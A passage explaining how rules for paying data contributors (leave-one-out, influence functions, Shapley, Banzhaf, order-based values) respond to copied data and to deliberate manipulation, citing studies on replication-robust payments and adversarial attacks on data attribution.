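w = 10c / (c + 0.01)

The prediction is 0 with no data, 9.90 with one copy of the example and 9.999 with 100. The correct value is 10, so the first copy removes nearly all the error. Suppose the example's owner supplies that copy and someone else adds the other 99. The table shows how four rules divide the rise in the prediction. The order-based rule credits each copy with the change in the prediction when it is added, and the Shapley value averages that change over all possible orders.

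| Rule | Owner's credit with the only copy | Owner's credit among 100 copies | Credit for the other 99 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 9.90 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Influence function | 0.10 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Shapley value | 9.90 | 0.10 | 9.90 |
| Order-based | 9.90 | 9.90 | 0.10 |

The influence function gives the example very little credit even when the data contains only one copy of it. The example's leverage is 0.99, so it pulls the fit close to itself and its residual is small, as happened with the lightest chair.

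Under leave-one-out payment, a single copy cuts the owner's credit from 9.90 to 0.05 and earns the copier almost nothing. A rival could use this to wipe out someone else's income. Influence functions create the same problem here.

Paying sellers by Shapley value rewards them for copying their data. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) describes two sellers with identical data who each receive half the payment. If one of them lists a second copy, that seller's share rises to two thirds and the other's falls to one third, although the buyer's model is no better. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that the copier's total payment keeps rising with every copy if data has diminishing returns and copies add nothing to the model.

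In an experiment in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019), one party supplied images of the digits 0 and 8, and a second supplied images of 2 and 8, then posed as several parties with the same data. This raised the second party's combined payment and lowered the first party's. Replacing accuracy with a different measure of value removed the advantage of copying.

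The 2020 paper also proves that leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value, which averages an example's marginal effect over all subsets with equal weight, do not reward copying under its conditions. For the two sellers, each copy's Banzhaf value is ½ when there are two copies and ¼ when there are three. The copier still receives ½ in total, but the other seller drops to ¼. This protection holds only if the marketplace pays the values unscaled. If it scales them up to divide a fixed sum, the copier again receives two thirds.

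*Rethinking Data Value* (2025) recommends an order-based version of the Shapley value, which averages an example's contribution only over orders that place originals before their copies. In an experiment with duplicate groups, this version left the original's value unchanged and assigned no value to the duplicates. It still assigned value to new data derived from the original when that data improved the model.

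An order-based rule encourages contributors to register their data before others do. Anyone who copied an unregistered work and uploaded it before its author did would receive the author's credit, and someone who later produced the same data independently would receive almost nothing. The rule therefore needs reliable evidence of who created what and when.

A buyer can also group the copies before scoring, measure the effect of removing the whole group, which is 9.999 for the 100 copies, and divide the payment among their suppliers by a rule agreed in advance. The number of copies then has almost no effect on the total. The buyer also has to group paraphrases and light edits, because a contributor who avoids being grouped is paid as a separate source.

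Contributors can raise their scores without copying anything. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studies a scheme that pays the owners of the 100 highest-scoring training examples for each test example. In one attack, a contributor makes small changes to an image until an earlier version of the model becomes less confident of the correct label. The changed image has a larger loss and gradient, which tends to raise its influence score. Across image and text tasks, the attack multiplied the contributor's share of the payment by 1.9 to 6.4. Random changes of the same size had little effect.

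A developer who pays for data according to attribution scores has an incentive to lower those scores. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) considers a scheme in which an independent party computes the scores after the developer has finished the model. It argues that the developer can reduce the share credited to authors through ordinary choices about later training, without knowing which attribution method will be used. When several parties train a model together, *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* shows that a participant can manipulate the attribution without making the shared model worse, so monitoring accuracy would not reveal this.
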